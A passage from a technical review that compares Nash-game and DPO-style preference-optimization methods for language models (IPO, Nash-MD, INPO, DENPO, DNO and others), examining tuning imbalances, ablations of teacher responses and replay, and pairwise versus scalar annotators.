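Because online IPO is a form of plain self-play, comparing it with IPO-MD tests whether the mixture helps. Online IPO won 51.5% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across pairs of models, so the two are indistinguishable.

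In a separate sweep with a learning rate below the best one, some mixing usually helped IPO-MD. Mixing may therefore partly compensate for other suboptimal settings. That could also explain why Nash-MD beat self-play in the earlier experiment by Munos and colleagues, who didn't tune the methods separately.

The theory also suggests that a fixed mixture mainly changes the regularization. Calandriello and colleagues show that when training against the mixture settles, the mixture is the Nash policy of a game with penalty

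$$\tau'=\frac{\tau}{1-w}.$$

With $w=0.125$, the penalty in that game is about 14% stronger than in plain self-play. The trained policy is somewhat further from the starting model than the mixture is. This applies to both IPO-MD and the practical version of Nash-MD, which have the same solution. The original Nash-MD theorem covers a different procedure, in which the weight on the starting model shrinks over time.

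Online IPO won 62.1% of its comparisons with Nash-MD, although the two methods solve nearly the same game. Online IPO's gradient estimate updates the probabilities of both summaries in a pair, while Nash-MD's updates only one. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which using both reduces the noise in each update. Nash-MD's learning rate was also about a third of online IPO's. The gap between these two Nash methods is about as large as the gap between online IPO and online DPO, which suggests that optimization details can matter as much as the choice of objective.

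### IPO and DPO differ even without cycles

The comparison of online IPO with online DPO is the best controlled in this group. Both methods used the same annotator, the same grid of penalty strengths, three seeds and fresh samples from their own policies. Online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons against online DPO, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

Online IPO aims for the Nash policy of the penalized game and online DPO generally settles elsewhere, so a Nash explanation is possible. But Calandriello and colleagues show that the two objectives have different solutions even with only two possible responses, unless the annotator is indifferent between them. A preference cycle needs at least three responses, so intransitivity can't be the source of that difference.

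The two-response case shows what the source is. Let $p$ be the probability that the annotator prefers A to B, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the policy's log-odds of choosing A over B, relative to the starting model. Setting the derivative of each loss to zero gives

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\frac{p-\frac12}{\tau},\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At the same $\tau$, DPO moves the policy further than IPO does, by a factor of about 4 when $p$ is close to one half, 4.6 at $p=0.8$ and 9.4 at $p=0.99$. The two solutions therefore roughly agree when DPO's $\tau$ is four or five times IPO's, provided that few preferences are nearly certain. Calandriello and colleagues found almost the same ratio when they searched a coarse grid, with the best $\tau$ at 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. The formulas also fit their observation that IPO's performance declines much faster than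 DPO's as $\tau$ grows.

Adjusting $\tau$ can't fully remove the difference between DPO and IPO, because DPO's target grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, whereas IPO's never exceeds $1/(2\tau)$. If the annotator is sometimes overconfident, this bound limits the effect on training. That could explain the 60.8% win rate, and the bound would help just as much if preferences were perfectly transitive.

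IPO's advantage also did not appear in the three-round test by Wu and colleagues, where IPO finished behind DPO. That test's different annotator, pair selection or model size could have changed the ranking.

Calandriello and colleagues interpret their table as showing that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash optimum than the other methods. Beating four or five other methods is weak evidence for that, because none of them was trained specifically to beat online IPO or IPO-MD.

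### INPO on an 8-billion-parameter model

With INPO, Zhang and colleagues applied the Nash approach to general chat benchmarks. They trained a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and reported a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a win rate of 37.8% on Arena-Hard. They describe this as a relative improvement of at least 27.7% over the best online methods, citing work on iterative training with reward models and SPPO.

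The 27.7% relative improvement is about 9 points, given INPO's LC win rate of 42.6%. INPO's score is also 3.8 points, or 10% in relative terms, above the 38.8% that Wu and colleagues published for SPPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Neither gap isolates the effect of the objective, because the annotators may have differed and the SPPO model also started from a different version of Llama-3.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a better-controlled comparison of INPO with XPO, a reward-based method that adds an exploration term to iterative DPO. This term lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference policy, which pushes the model toward other responses. Both methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained for three rounds of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts each, and used the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the annotator.

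The same experiment includes DENPO, a new Nash method based on INPO. The table reports averages over three training runs, with standard deviations after the ±. The fractions give the inverse step size $1/\eta$ relative to INPO's default of 0.0075. GPT-4 Turbo judged the LC win rates, and GPT-4o mini judged the other two benchmarks.

| Model | $1/\eta$ | AlpacaEval 2.0 LC win rate | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
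|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.6% | 6.64 | 36.4% |
| XPO | – | 40.8% ± 0.6 | 6.91 ± 0.05 | 45.3% ± 2.6 |
| INPO | default | 45.8% ± 0.5 | 6.99 ± 0.05 | 50.8% ± 1.9 |
| INPO | 1/2 | 44.2% ± 1.8 | 6.92 ± 0.07 | 48.6% ± 2.0 |
| INPO | 1/4 | 39.6% ± 1.8 | 6.47 ± 0.11 | 38.7% ± 2.4 |
| INPO | 1/8 | 26.8% ± 1.6 | 5.38 ± 0.35 | 17.7% ± 5.4 |
| DENPO | default | 44.3% ± 0.8 | 6.93 ± 0.07 | 50.7% ± 2.1 |
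| DENPO | 1/2 | 45.5% ± 0.9 | 6.97 ± 0.14 | 53.1% ± 2.2 |
| DENPO | 1/4 | 47.5% ± 2.1 | 7.04 ± 0.08 | 51.4% ± 3.0 |
| DENPO | 1/8 | 47.9% ± 1.5 | 7.04 ± 0.09 | 55.1% ± 2.2 |

At its default setting, INPO leads XPO by 5.1 points on the LC win rate. The standard deviations are too small for variation between training runs to explain this lead. XPO still achieves 71% of INPO's gain over the starting model. INPO's relative lead is about 12% on both AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, less than half of what Zhang and colleagues reported over their own baselines.

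Preference cycles can't have produced INPO's lead, because the annotator gives each response a single score. Other differences between INPO and XPO could have produced it. XPO draws half of its responses from the starting model, so its data are less on-policy than INPO's. It also keeps the starting model as its reference policy, while INPO uses a blend of the starting model and the current one. Their losses also differ, and XPO adds the exploration term. Extra computation doesn't explain INPO's lead, since XPO generated twice as many responses and took about twice as many optimizer steps per round.

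### When a Nash method falls below its starting model

INPO's results depend heavily on the step size. With $1/\eta$ at a quarter of the default, INPO scores below XPO on every measure. At an eighth, it scores below its starting model in all three runs on all four metrics, including a second AlpacaEval score judged by GPT-4o mini. The LC win rates of the best and worst INPO settings are 19 points apart, almost four times INPO's lead over XPO.

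The reason is INPO's loss, which trains the policy to widen the log-probability gap between winner and loser by $1/(2\eta)$, or about 67 at the default $\eta$. At an eighth of the default, the target is about 533, so the policy would have to raise the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by a factor of $e^{533}$.

The KL coefficient $\tau$ changed along with the step size, so the effect of regularization has to be considered separately. $\tau$ was 0.0025 for the first two settings and then halved at each further step. The weight on the starting model in INPO's blend is $\eta\tau$, which was one third at the default and two thirds at the other three settings. From the 1/2 setting to the 1/8 setting, the blend's weights therefore stayed the same, and the target was the only hyperparameter in the loss that changed. The LC win rate fell from 44.2% to 26.8% between those two settings.

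A smaller $\tau$ weakens the game's penalty, and a larger $\eta$ makes the steps towards its solution bigger. Either change makes the training more aggressive. All these runs used the same annotator, the same prompts and, apart from the penalty, the same preference game, yet the result ranged from 17 points above the starting model to 2 points below it.

DENPO adds two components to INPO. The first is a regularizer that rewards the policy for keeping its own recent responses likely, which holds it close to the previous policy. The second is an explorer, a separate policy that searches for responses whose probability the latest update increased. DENPO then trains on pairs of responses, one from the learner and one from the explorer.

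The theoretical reason for adding the explorer is a weakness that INPO shares with online DPO. Both train only on responses that the current policy tends to write, so if the starting model almost never writes a certain excellent response, neither method may find it in a reasonable time. Self-play doesn't remove this limit of on-policy sampling. The 2026 paper proves that, in some games, the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with $1/\tau$.

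In the experiment, DENPO's main advantage was that it tolerated large steps. At the default step size, it scored slightly below INPO on every measure. At eight times the default, where INPO collapsed, DENPO had its highest average scores. With each method at its best setting, DENPO led by 2.1 points on the LC win rate and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, but by only 0.05 on MT-Bench, which is within the variation between runs.

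Several other changes could have contributed to those leads. DENPO took 311 optimizer steps per round, including those that trained the explorer, while INPO took 109. DENPO used every prompt, whereas INPO discarded the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins. DENPO also estimated win rates from four comparison responses instead of running INPO's tournament.

A single-seed follow-up trained INPO for six rounds to roughly match the computing time of DENPO's three. On AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o mini, INPO ended at 45.6% and DENPO at 57.9%. INPO's best earlier checkpoint scored 54.0%, so stopping there would have raised its final score by 8.5 points, more than twice DENPO's lead over that checkpoint.

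### How much tuning each side received

The table summarizes the comparisons. Its last column lists anything that changed besides the objective or the opponent. Percentages are the share of comparisons that the first method won, and the last two results are differences in LC win rate.

| Comparison | Starting model | Annotators | New samples | Reference policy | Result | Runs | What else changed |
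|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play against RL, Munos and colleagues | T5, 770M | Pairwise against scalar | Every step | Fixed for both | 48.9% | 1 | Annotator |
| Nash-MD against RL, Munos and colleagues | T5, 770M | Pairwise against scalar | Every step | Fixed for both | 59.8% | 1 | Annotator; best of several mixtures |
| Nash-MD against RL, Calandriello and colleagues | T5, 770M | Pairwise against scalar | Every step | Fixed for both | 72.9% | 3 | Annotator; choice of checkpoint |
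| Online IPO against online DPO | T5, 770M | Same pairwise model | Every step | Fixed for both | 60.8% | 3 | Nothing, apart from each method's tuned penalty |
| Online IPO against IPO-MD | T5, 770M | Same pairwise model | Every step | Fixed for both | 51.5% | 3 | Nothing |
| INPO against XPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Same scalar model | Three rounds | Blend against fixed | +5.1 points | 3 | Source of samples; reference policy; exploration term |
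| DENPO against INPO, best settings | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Same scalar model | Three rounds | Blend for both | +2.1 points | 3 | Source of samples; added regularizer; optimizer steps |

Nash-MD's win rate against RL was 59.8% in one experiment and 72.9% in a later one, although both used the same penalty for each method, the same mixture weight, models of the same sizes and the same judge.

Unequal tuning probably explains much of the increase. Calandriello and colleagues chose their RL baseline from six penalty strengths after 10,000 steps and then left it unchanged. They trained the other methods for up to 30,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 2,000. With five penalty strengths, online IPO and online DPO each had 75 candidates. They selected each method's best candidate by its win rate against the RL baseline, which favored candidates that were good at beating that particular model.

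They then retrained each method with new seeds and used different prompts for the final comparison, which removes most of the luck from the selection but not the advantage of longer training and a larger search. The win rates of 72% to 79% over RL are therefore poor evidence about the objective. The comparison between online IPO and online DPO is much more reliable, because both went through the same search.

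The 2026 experiment has a subtler imbalance, which favors DENPO. INPO and DENPO each had four settings, but none used a smaller step than INPO's default. INPO's scores improved as the step shrank to that default, so an even smaller step might have worked better. DENPO improved as the step grew and did best with the largest one tested.

The comparison includes XPO at only one setting. Halving $1/\eta$ once lowered INPO's LC win rate by 1.7 points, and halving it twice, with a lower KL coefficient the second time, lowered it by 6.2. If XPO is similarly sensitive to its settings, a choice as poor as the second of these would be enough to explain INPO's entire 5.1-point lead.

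## Direct Nash Optimization and the role of teacher responses

INPO and XPO learn only from responses written by some version of the model being trained. DNO also trains on responses from a much stronger teacher, and it reuses some training pairs from earlier rounds. Ordinary iterative DPO could do both too, so their effects have to be separated from those of the game formulation.

Rosset and colleagues introduced DNO in April 2024. Tsai and colleagues later re-implemented it independently and removed its components one at a time. They ran the experiments in 2024 but published the results in 2026.

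### One round of training

Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They split about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts, one for each round. In each round, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo added a gold response and scored all six. The model then trained with the DPO loss on pairs of responses whose scores differed by a large margin.

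To form the pairs, Rosset and colleagues match each response that scored 5 or 6 with every response that scored at least two points lower. A one-point gap is enough if the higher-scoring response came from the model being trained. They also replay up to 30% of the previous round's training pairs and 15% of those from the round before that, to stop the model from returning to bad behavior that earlier rounds had corrected.

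The gold response from GPT-4 Turbo changes the game as well as the data, because a response's rank now depends on both how it compares with that answer and its win rate against the current policy.

### The original results

Rosset and colleagues compared DNO with several other methods that used the same prompts and teacher. Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) always treats a fixed target response as better than the model's own responses. Their version used responses from the teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, as the targets. DNO-Restrictive keeps the annotator's scores but trains only on pairs in which the teacher's response won. DNO-Lookahead pools the pairs from all three rounds of DNO, shuffles them, and trains the starting model on them once.

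The last column gives each method's gain in LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 as a share of DNO's.

| Training | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Share of DNO's LC gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76% | 6.99% | – |
| Imitating GPT-4 Turbo's responses | 11.62% | 7.96% | 7% |
| SPIN-style | 16.18% | 16.13% | 46% |
| DNO-Lookahead | 18.58% | 18.28% | 66% |
| Offline DPO | 19.49% | 18.22% | 74% |
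| DNO-Restrictive | 21.61% | 19.21% | 92% |
| DNO | 22.59% | 24.97% | 100% |

Offline DPO, trained for four epochs on pairs with a large gap in quality, achieved about three quarters of DNO's LC gain without any fresh samples. In a one-epoch test, discarding the one-third of pairs with the smallest gaps raised offline DPO's raw win rate from 9.60% to 11.60%. Selecting pairs by quality gap therefore helps even without online data or a game formulation.

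DNO-Restrictive is even more informative because it never compares two of the model's own responses, so it isn't self-play in the usual sense. It still came within 1 point of DNO's length-controlled win rate. DNO led by 5.8 points in raw win rate, but its responses were also about 24% longer.

Like DNO-Restrictive, SPIN-style training always treats the teacher's response as the preferred one, but it scored 5.4 points lower, probably because many of its labels were wrong. By the third round, DNO-Restrictive had only 9,900 new pairs in which the annotator scored the teacher's response clearly higher. SPIN would have created about 100,000 pairs from the same number of prompts, including many in which the model's own response was as good or better.

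DNO-Lookahead uses the same pairs as DNO in a different order, so it tests whether timing matters. Its LC win rate was 4 points lower than DNO's, which agrees with the shuffling experiments by Tang's group. But restarting from the initial model probably also removed DNO's reset of the reference policy, so the gap may not be due to timing alone. On MT-Bench, DNO-Lookahead scored higher than DNO, 7.70 against 7.48.

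These gains are all inflated because Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5 after only one epoch of its original fine-tuning. Two more epochs of that fine-tuning would have raised the LC win rate to 15.90%, an increase equal to 43% of DNO's gain and almost enough to match the SPIN-style result.

DNO's best-known score, an LC win rate of 33%, comes from a larger experiment with about 600,000 prompts and six rounds. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a gold response to every prompt. After three rounds, the model had trained on about five times as many prompts as in the smaller experiment, but its LC win rate was slightly lower, at 21.81%. The rise to 33% came in the last three rounds, each with new prompts and new gold responses.

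### The re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 with GPT-4o as both teacher and annotator. They measured win rates mainly against GPT-4o, which was also the judge, so their scores aren't comparable with standard AlpacaEval 2.0 results.

Llama's LC win rate rose from 31.71% to 39.01% after one round, 41.57% after two and 45.32% after three. Mistral's rose from 6.77% to 18.44%. Offline DPO reached 37.02% on Llama and 7.05% on Mistral, but it used UltraFeedback's stored responses, which older models had generated and GPT-4 had rated. DNO's lead over offline DPO could therefore come from fresh samples, newer labels, better gold responses or replay.

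Tsai and colleagues also tried open-weight annotators in place of GPT-4o. The smaller Llama kept 62% of its LC gain with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the annotator, and Mistral kept 82% of its gain with Mistral Large 2. The rating step therefore doesn't need a proprietary model. It's unclear from these runs how much the ratings contribute relative to the gold responses, because Tsai and colleagues did not record which model had written the gold responses.

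Their runs of SPPO and online DPO ended at 31.28% and 29.92%, both below Llama's score before this training. They tried only two learning rates for these methods and draw no conclusion from the results. Other teams have improved similar models with both methods, so the failures probably reflect poor settings. DNO's lead of 14 to 15 points over these runs is not evidence that DNO is better.

### Removing gold responses and replay

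For the ablations, Tsai and colleagues trained Llama again in a separate configuration, where the full method scored 43.90%. Most of the variants should be compared with that score. The version without replay should be compared with the DNO run with replay in the last row, because both started from checkpoints already fine-tuned on highly rated UltraFeedback responses.

| Variant | LC win rate against GPT-4o | Raw win rate against GPT-4o | LC win rate against GPT-4-0613 | Raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 |
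|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.71% | 35.51% | 49.64% | 62.19% |
| Full DNO | 43.90% | 41.77% | 69.46% | 64.21% |
| Without gold responses | 36.97% | 40.91% | 55.36% | 66.15% |
| Gold response always wins (SPIN-style) | 35.17% | 41.99% | 50.30% | 66.81% |
| Only pairs won by the gold response (DNO-Restrictive) | 37.98% | 38.62% | 60.16% | 60.51% |
| Without replay, after fine-tuning | 35.00% | 41.61% | 50.10% | 67.45% |
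| With replay, after fine-tuning | 44.92% | 45.14% | 68.96% | 69.30% |

Without gold responses, the model achieved only 43% of the full method's LC gain over the starting model. This version of the method is essentially iterative DPO on the model's own samples, with replay.

The effect appears much smaller in the raw win rates. Removing the gold responses lowered the raw win rate by 0.9 points against GPT-4o but raised it by 1.9 points against GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4. The full method's responses were twice as long as those of the version without gold responses, so the apparent benefit depends heavily on the length correction.

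The evidence for replay is more consistent. In the matched comparison, removing replay lowered the LC win rate against GPT-4o by 9.9 points and the raw win rate by 3.5. Both measures also fell against GPT-4-0613.

The matched run with replay scored 36.85% after its first round and 44.92% after its third, while the run without replay finished at 35.00%. Replay cannot affect the first round, because there are no earlier pairs to reuse. If the two runs scored similarly after that round, the run without replay did not improve over two more rounds of fresh samples and gold responses.

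This result complicates the case for on-policy data as well as the case for the game formulation. Removing replay made the training data more on-policy, yet the score fell. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a model no longer trained on old pairs may return to behavior that earlier training had penalized, but they did not examine the responses to test this. The iterative DPO baseline in the SPPO experiment had no replay, so it may understate what iterative DPO can achieve.

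The annotator's scores left no preference cycles among a prompt's responses, so replay had none to counteract. This weakens the argument that replay belongs to the game formulation because playing against a mixture of past opponents can stop a policy from cycling. Developers can also replay old pairs in iterative DPO simply because models forget.

Together, the ablations suggest that much of DNO's length-controlled gain depends on teacher data and replay, neither of which the game requires. But they don't show how much of the gain comes from each component. The score drops by 6.9 points without gold responses and, in a matched comparison, by 9.9 without replay. These drops add up to more than the full method's gain of 12.2 points, so the components must interact or the measurements must be noisy.

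### DNO without self-comparison

Tsai and colleagues also varied how many responses the model wrote to each prompt. The LC win rate changed by at most 2.1 points and showed no trend.

| Responses per prompt | LC win rate against GPT-4o | Raw win rate against GPT-4o | Pairs of two own responses | All selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.90% | 39.68% | 0 | 6,733 |
| 3 | 45.96% | 41.37% | 7,793 | 28,346 |
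| 5 | 43.90% | 41.77% | 33,379 | 68,524 |
| 7 | 44.15% | 38.75% | 45,614 | 68,819 |

With one response per prompt, every pair compares the model's response with GPT-4o's, so the opponent is fixed and the training is no longer self-play. The model's LC win rate was still 1 point higher than with five responses per prompt, even though it trained on about a tenth as many pairs. Its raw win rate was 2.1 points lower, but sampling error in the evaluation could explain that difference.

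If the gains came from the model competing against itself, this version should have done clearly worse. It still had fresh samples, gold responses and replay, the parts of DNO that iterative DPO can also use.

Training seems to work better when the model's own responses can win. They won 40% of the pairs in the one-response run. DNO-Restrictive, which excludes such pairs, had an LC win rate 6.9 points lower. One reason may be that a teacher's responses help less as the model improves. In the main Llama run, the number of new pairs that the gold response won fell from 25,093 in the first round to 6,057 in the third. By then, GPT-4o rated the model's responses slightly higher on average than its own. Rosset and colleagues saw the same trend, although allowing the model's responses to win raised the LC win rate by only 1 point in their experiments.

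### Limits of the ablations

Each result from Tsai and colleagues comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Their two runs of the full method give some indication of it, differing by 1.4 points in LC win rate and by 40% in average response length.

In a separate pipeline, Tsai and colleagues raised the minimum score gap between winner and loser from one point to five. The number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the LC win rate stayed between 36.60% and 38.99%. At the usual gap of two points, the win rate was 37.72%, 6.2 points below the full method in the other ablations. Unintended differences in implementation may therefore matter almost as much as removing the gold responses, so Tsai and colleagues compare the runs in this pipeline only with one another.

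The score without gold responses, 36.97%, is almost identical to offline DPO's 37.02%. But the two runs used different data and amounts of training, so the similar scores don't establish that fresh samples add nothing without a teacher. Tsai and colleagues describe two useful controls that they did not run. One is offline DPO with the same training budget as the ablations. The other is offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round, including the gold responses, with the same number of updates as full DNO. The second control would show whether sampling again in later rounds adds anything to one batch of teacher-rated data.

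They also did not test DNO with an annotator whose preferences contain cycles, so their results can show that other components matter but not how DNO handles intransitive preferences.

### Teacher responses in plain DPO

*WPO* (2024), which proposes reweighting DPO's training pairs, includes an experiment close to the control on first-round pairs. Its baseline is a single round of plain DPO on candidates built as in DNO, with five responses from the starting model and one from GPT-4 Turbo, which also scored the candidates. The baseline used no resampling, replay or changing opponent.

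On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.0% to 44.2%, averaged over five seeds. Offline DPO on UltraFeedback's stored pairs reached 28.2%. The same change of data raised DPO's score on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B from 20.6% to 37.9%. The loss was the same, so these differences of 16 to 17 points come entirely from the data. They are far larger than the variation between seeds.

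The gold responses account for only part of the difference, since the samples and labels also changed. In the SimPO experiments, one round of DPO on the same Llama model's own responses, labelled by PairRM, reached 40.3% from the same starting score. Gold responses and a stronger annotator therefore added about 4 points, as far as results from two teams can be compared. Most of the benefit on this model seems achievable without a teacher.

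A comparison using the reweighted loss from *WPO* separates the two sources better. Both models did best when trained on a combination of their own responses and GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral did slightly worse when trained only on its own responses than on stored ones, apparently because its own were too poor to learn from. A teacher should help most when a model's responses are weak, because comparing them with each other can't show the model what a much better response looks like.

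The reweighting, which gives more weight to pairs the current model is likely to produce, also suggests why DNO-Restrictive works so well. Applying the weight only to the rejected response gave about the same results as applying it to both. Rejected responses may need to come from the model itself, so that training corrects mistakes it makes, while preferred responses can come from elsewhere.

Even responses from an ordinary mix of other models can help. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained two Llama-3.1-based models with plain DPO on equal numbers of pairs. It labelled responses with a scalar reward model, which rules out preference cycles. On UltraFeedback prompts, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached an LC win rate of 27.28% with its own responses, 27.87% with other models' responses and 29.41% with a mixture. Across both models and two datasets, the mixture scored 1.5 to 5.9 points higher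 than the better single source.

Li and Khashabi found that Llama's own responses gave better results in mathematics and coding, by 5.7 and 7.0 points, while other models' responses were about 3 points better for creative writing and personal recommendations. Each category contains only some of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, so the individual differences are uncertain.

### How much a stronger teacher explains

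Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested whether a teacher's responses are useful enough that a developer could imitate them and skip preference training. They noted that many models first learned to imitate GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. An improvement in the second stage could come from access to a better model rather than from preference training.

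The experiments used single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and base models from several families. One version of each model was fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on the rest using preferences from GPT-4 or Claude. For most models, this raised the win rate on the original AlpacaEval by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's responses alone. But fine-tuning on the annotator's responses to all the prompts did as well or better for every base model. When the same strong model served as teacher and annotator, DPO added little or nothing.

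The evaluation should have favoured preference training, because the judge was the same model as the annotator and used the same instructions. But the tuning favoured imitation, because Sharma and colleagues tried several learning rates for imitation and only one for DPO.

A simulated choice among 100 actions illustrates this explanation. The teacher usually picks actions near the 80th percentile of quality, and the student picks actions near the 40th. Preference training improves the student, but it has few good actions to reinforce, so imitating the teacher works better. If the student sometimes produced better actions than the teacher, preference training could overtake imitation. DNO is meant to combine the benefits of imitation and preference training by including the teacher's response among the student's own.

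Sharma and colleagues had already done something similar, building each preference pair from one teacher response and one response from the model being trained, because this gave better results than two responses from the model. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on each other's preference data. Mistral won 71.1% of comparisons after training on its own data and 68.5% after training on Llama's. Llama won 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's. With standard errors of about 1.7 points, neither difference is clear evidence that a model needs its own samples in this setting.

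Tsai and colleagues' finding doesn't carry over directly to DNO. They ran one round of DPO, evaluated it without length control, and caution that the result depends on the base model and the quality of the sampled responses. They also did not train a model to imitate GPT-4o's gold responses, so they have no imitation baseline. Rosset and colleagues did train Orca-2.5 to imitate GPT-4 Turbo, and it gained less than 1 point in LC win rate, while DNO-Restrictive gained almost 11 by contrasting the same teacher's responses with the model's own. In DNO, the teacher's responses seem to help mainly as the preferred responses in these pairs, and much less as text to imitate.

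## Stronger and differently built preference models

An annotator labels the responses, whichever model wrote them, and papers on Nash methods often use a pairwise preference model as the annotator instead of a reward model. The pairwise model may identify the better response more often, which should help any algorithm, including iterative DPO. It can also express preference cycles, and only this second difference gives the game formulation a potential advantage over reward maximization.

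### How the two kinds of annotator work

A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so a developer compares two responses by subtracting their scores. A pairwise model takes the prompt and both responses together as input and outputs the probability that the first response is better.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds a pairwise preference model from an ordinary language model. The model takes the prompt and two responses, labelled A and B, as a single text and is trained to output the letter of the better response. The probability it assigns to the letter A is used as the probability that response A is better.

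A pairwise preference model may favor whichever response comes first, so Ye's group randomly swaps the order during training. Swapping reduces the bias, but it doesn't guarantee that the probabilities for the two orders sum to one, as the preference game requires. Running the model on both orders and averaging the results fixes this but doubles the computation.

An annotator doesn't have to read both responses together to express cycles. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), reads each response separately but gives it a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest case, the vector has two entries, $(a,b)$, and the preference probability is

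$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(a_1b_2-b_1a_2).$$

If $b=1$ for every response, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry with score $a$. But three responses whose vectors have length 1 and are spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time. Whether a model reads responses together and whether it can express cycles are therefore separate design choices, although most experiments change both at once.

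### Higher accuracy without cycles

A pairwise model can be more accurate even when preferences are transitive. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time, A beats C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. There is no cycle, and the correct ranking is A, B, C.

A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to many comparisons, with the three responses appearing equally often, ranks the responses by average win rate, as the DPO loss does on fresh pairs. These averages are about 51% for A, 66% for B and 33% for C, counting each response as tied with itself. The reward model therefore scores B above A, even though A beats B 51% of the time. A pairwise model can learn that probability directly.

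The mistake depends on which policy generated the responses. If C makes up less than about 2% of them, the reward model ranks A first. Munos and colleagues identified this dependence in reward models. They add that a pairwise model can keep what it has learned from one round of training to the next, although with limited data it also becomes less reliable on unfamiliar responses.

A pairwise model may also have an easier task to learn. When two solutions to a math problem disagree, it can look for the step where they diverge, whereas a reward model has to score each solution alone on a common scale. Correct solutions should beat incorrect ones without any cycles, so a good enough reward model could make the same choices.

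### Accuracy after training on the same data

In Munos and colleagues' summarization experiment, the pairwise model was about 2 percentage points more accurate than the reward model trained on the same human comparisons. Ye and colleagues made a similar comparison with two larger sets of models. For each set, they trained a pairwise model and a reward model from the same checkpoint on the same preference data, then tested both on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses.

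Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) provide a third comparison in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*. They used the same data to train a pairwise model for their Nash method, MPO, and a reward model for its baselines. The averages below are simple means of the four categories.

| Experiment | Annotator | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, Gemma-2B | Reward model | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 | 72.8 |
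| Ye and colleagues, Gemma-2B | Pairwise model | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| Ye and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Ye and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Pairwise model | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 | 87.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 98.9 | 66.1 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 86.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Pairwise model | 97.6 | 66.7 | 90.4 | 93.3 | 87.0 |

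In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, most of the improvement came from the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and coding. The pairwise models led the reward model by 6.5 and 7.0 points in this category. In every other category, the two were within 2 points of each other, and the reward model was sometimes slightly ahead. The training data contained little mathematics or code, so Ye's group suggests that pairwise models may generalize better.

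Their comparison may understate the pairwise advantage, because they chose the data mixture and hyperparameters mainly for the reward model, after more than 2,000 GPU-hours of tuning, and reused most of those settings for the pairwise model. They also note that the much smaller PairRM performs about as well as a reward model based on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

Wang and colleagues found a much smaller advantage, 1.6 points in reasoning and 0.7 on average. The data and training recipe therefore seem to affect how much a pairwise design helps.

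RewardBench can't show whether any of these gains come from cycles, because each test item compares only two responses. A reward model that scored the better response higher in every item would be 100% accurate. Higher accuracy is a reason to use a pairwise annotator, but not evidence that the preferences are intransitive.

### INPO with matched annotators

Zhang and colleagues ran both INPO and iterative DPO with each kind of annotator, so their baseline had the same labels available as their Nash method. Both annotators were based on Llama-3-8B. SPPO needs preference probabilities, so they ran it only with the pairwise model.

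All methods started from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. The rows for INPO without the fixed reference come from a separate ablation that sets the penalty $\tau$ to zero, which turns the method into IPO run in rounds.

| Method | Annotator | AlpacaEval 2.0 LC win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.0% | 10.2% | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% | 8.22 |
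| Iterative DPO | Pairwise model | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Pairwise model | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
| INPO without fixed reference | Reward model | 35.4% | 33.6% | 8.10 |
| INPO without fixed reference | Pairwise model | 41.6% | 36.5% | 8.31 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% | 8.27 |
| INPO | Pairwise model | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

Switching to the pairwise model as annotator raised INPO's LC win rate by 5.0 points but iterative DPO's by only 0.2. On Arena-Hard, however, iterative DPO gained more, improving by 5.4 points compared with 3.1 for INPO. Arena-Hard consists largely of technical problems, so these gains fit the finding that pairwise models are better at judging reasoning.

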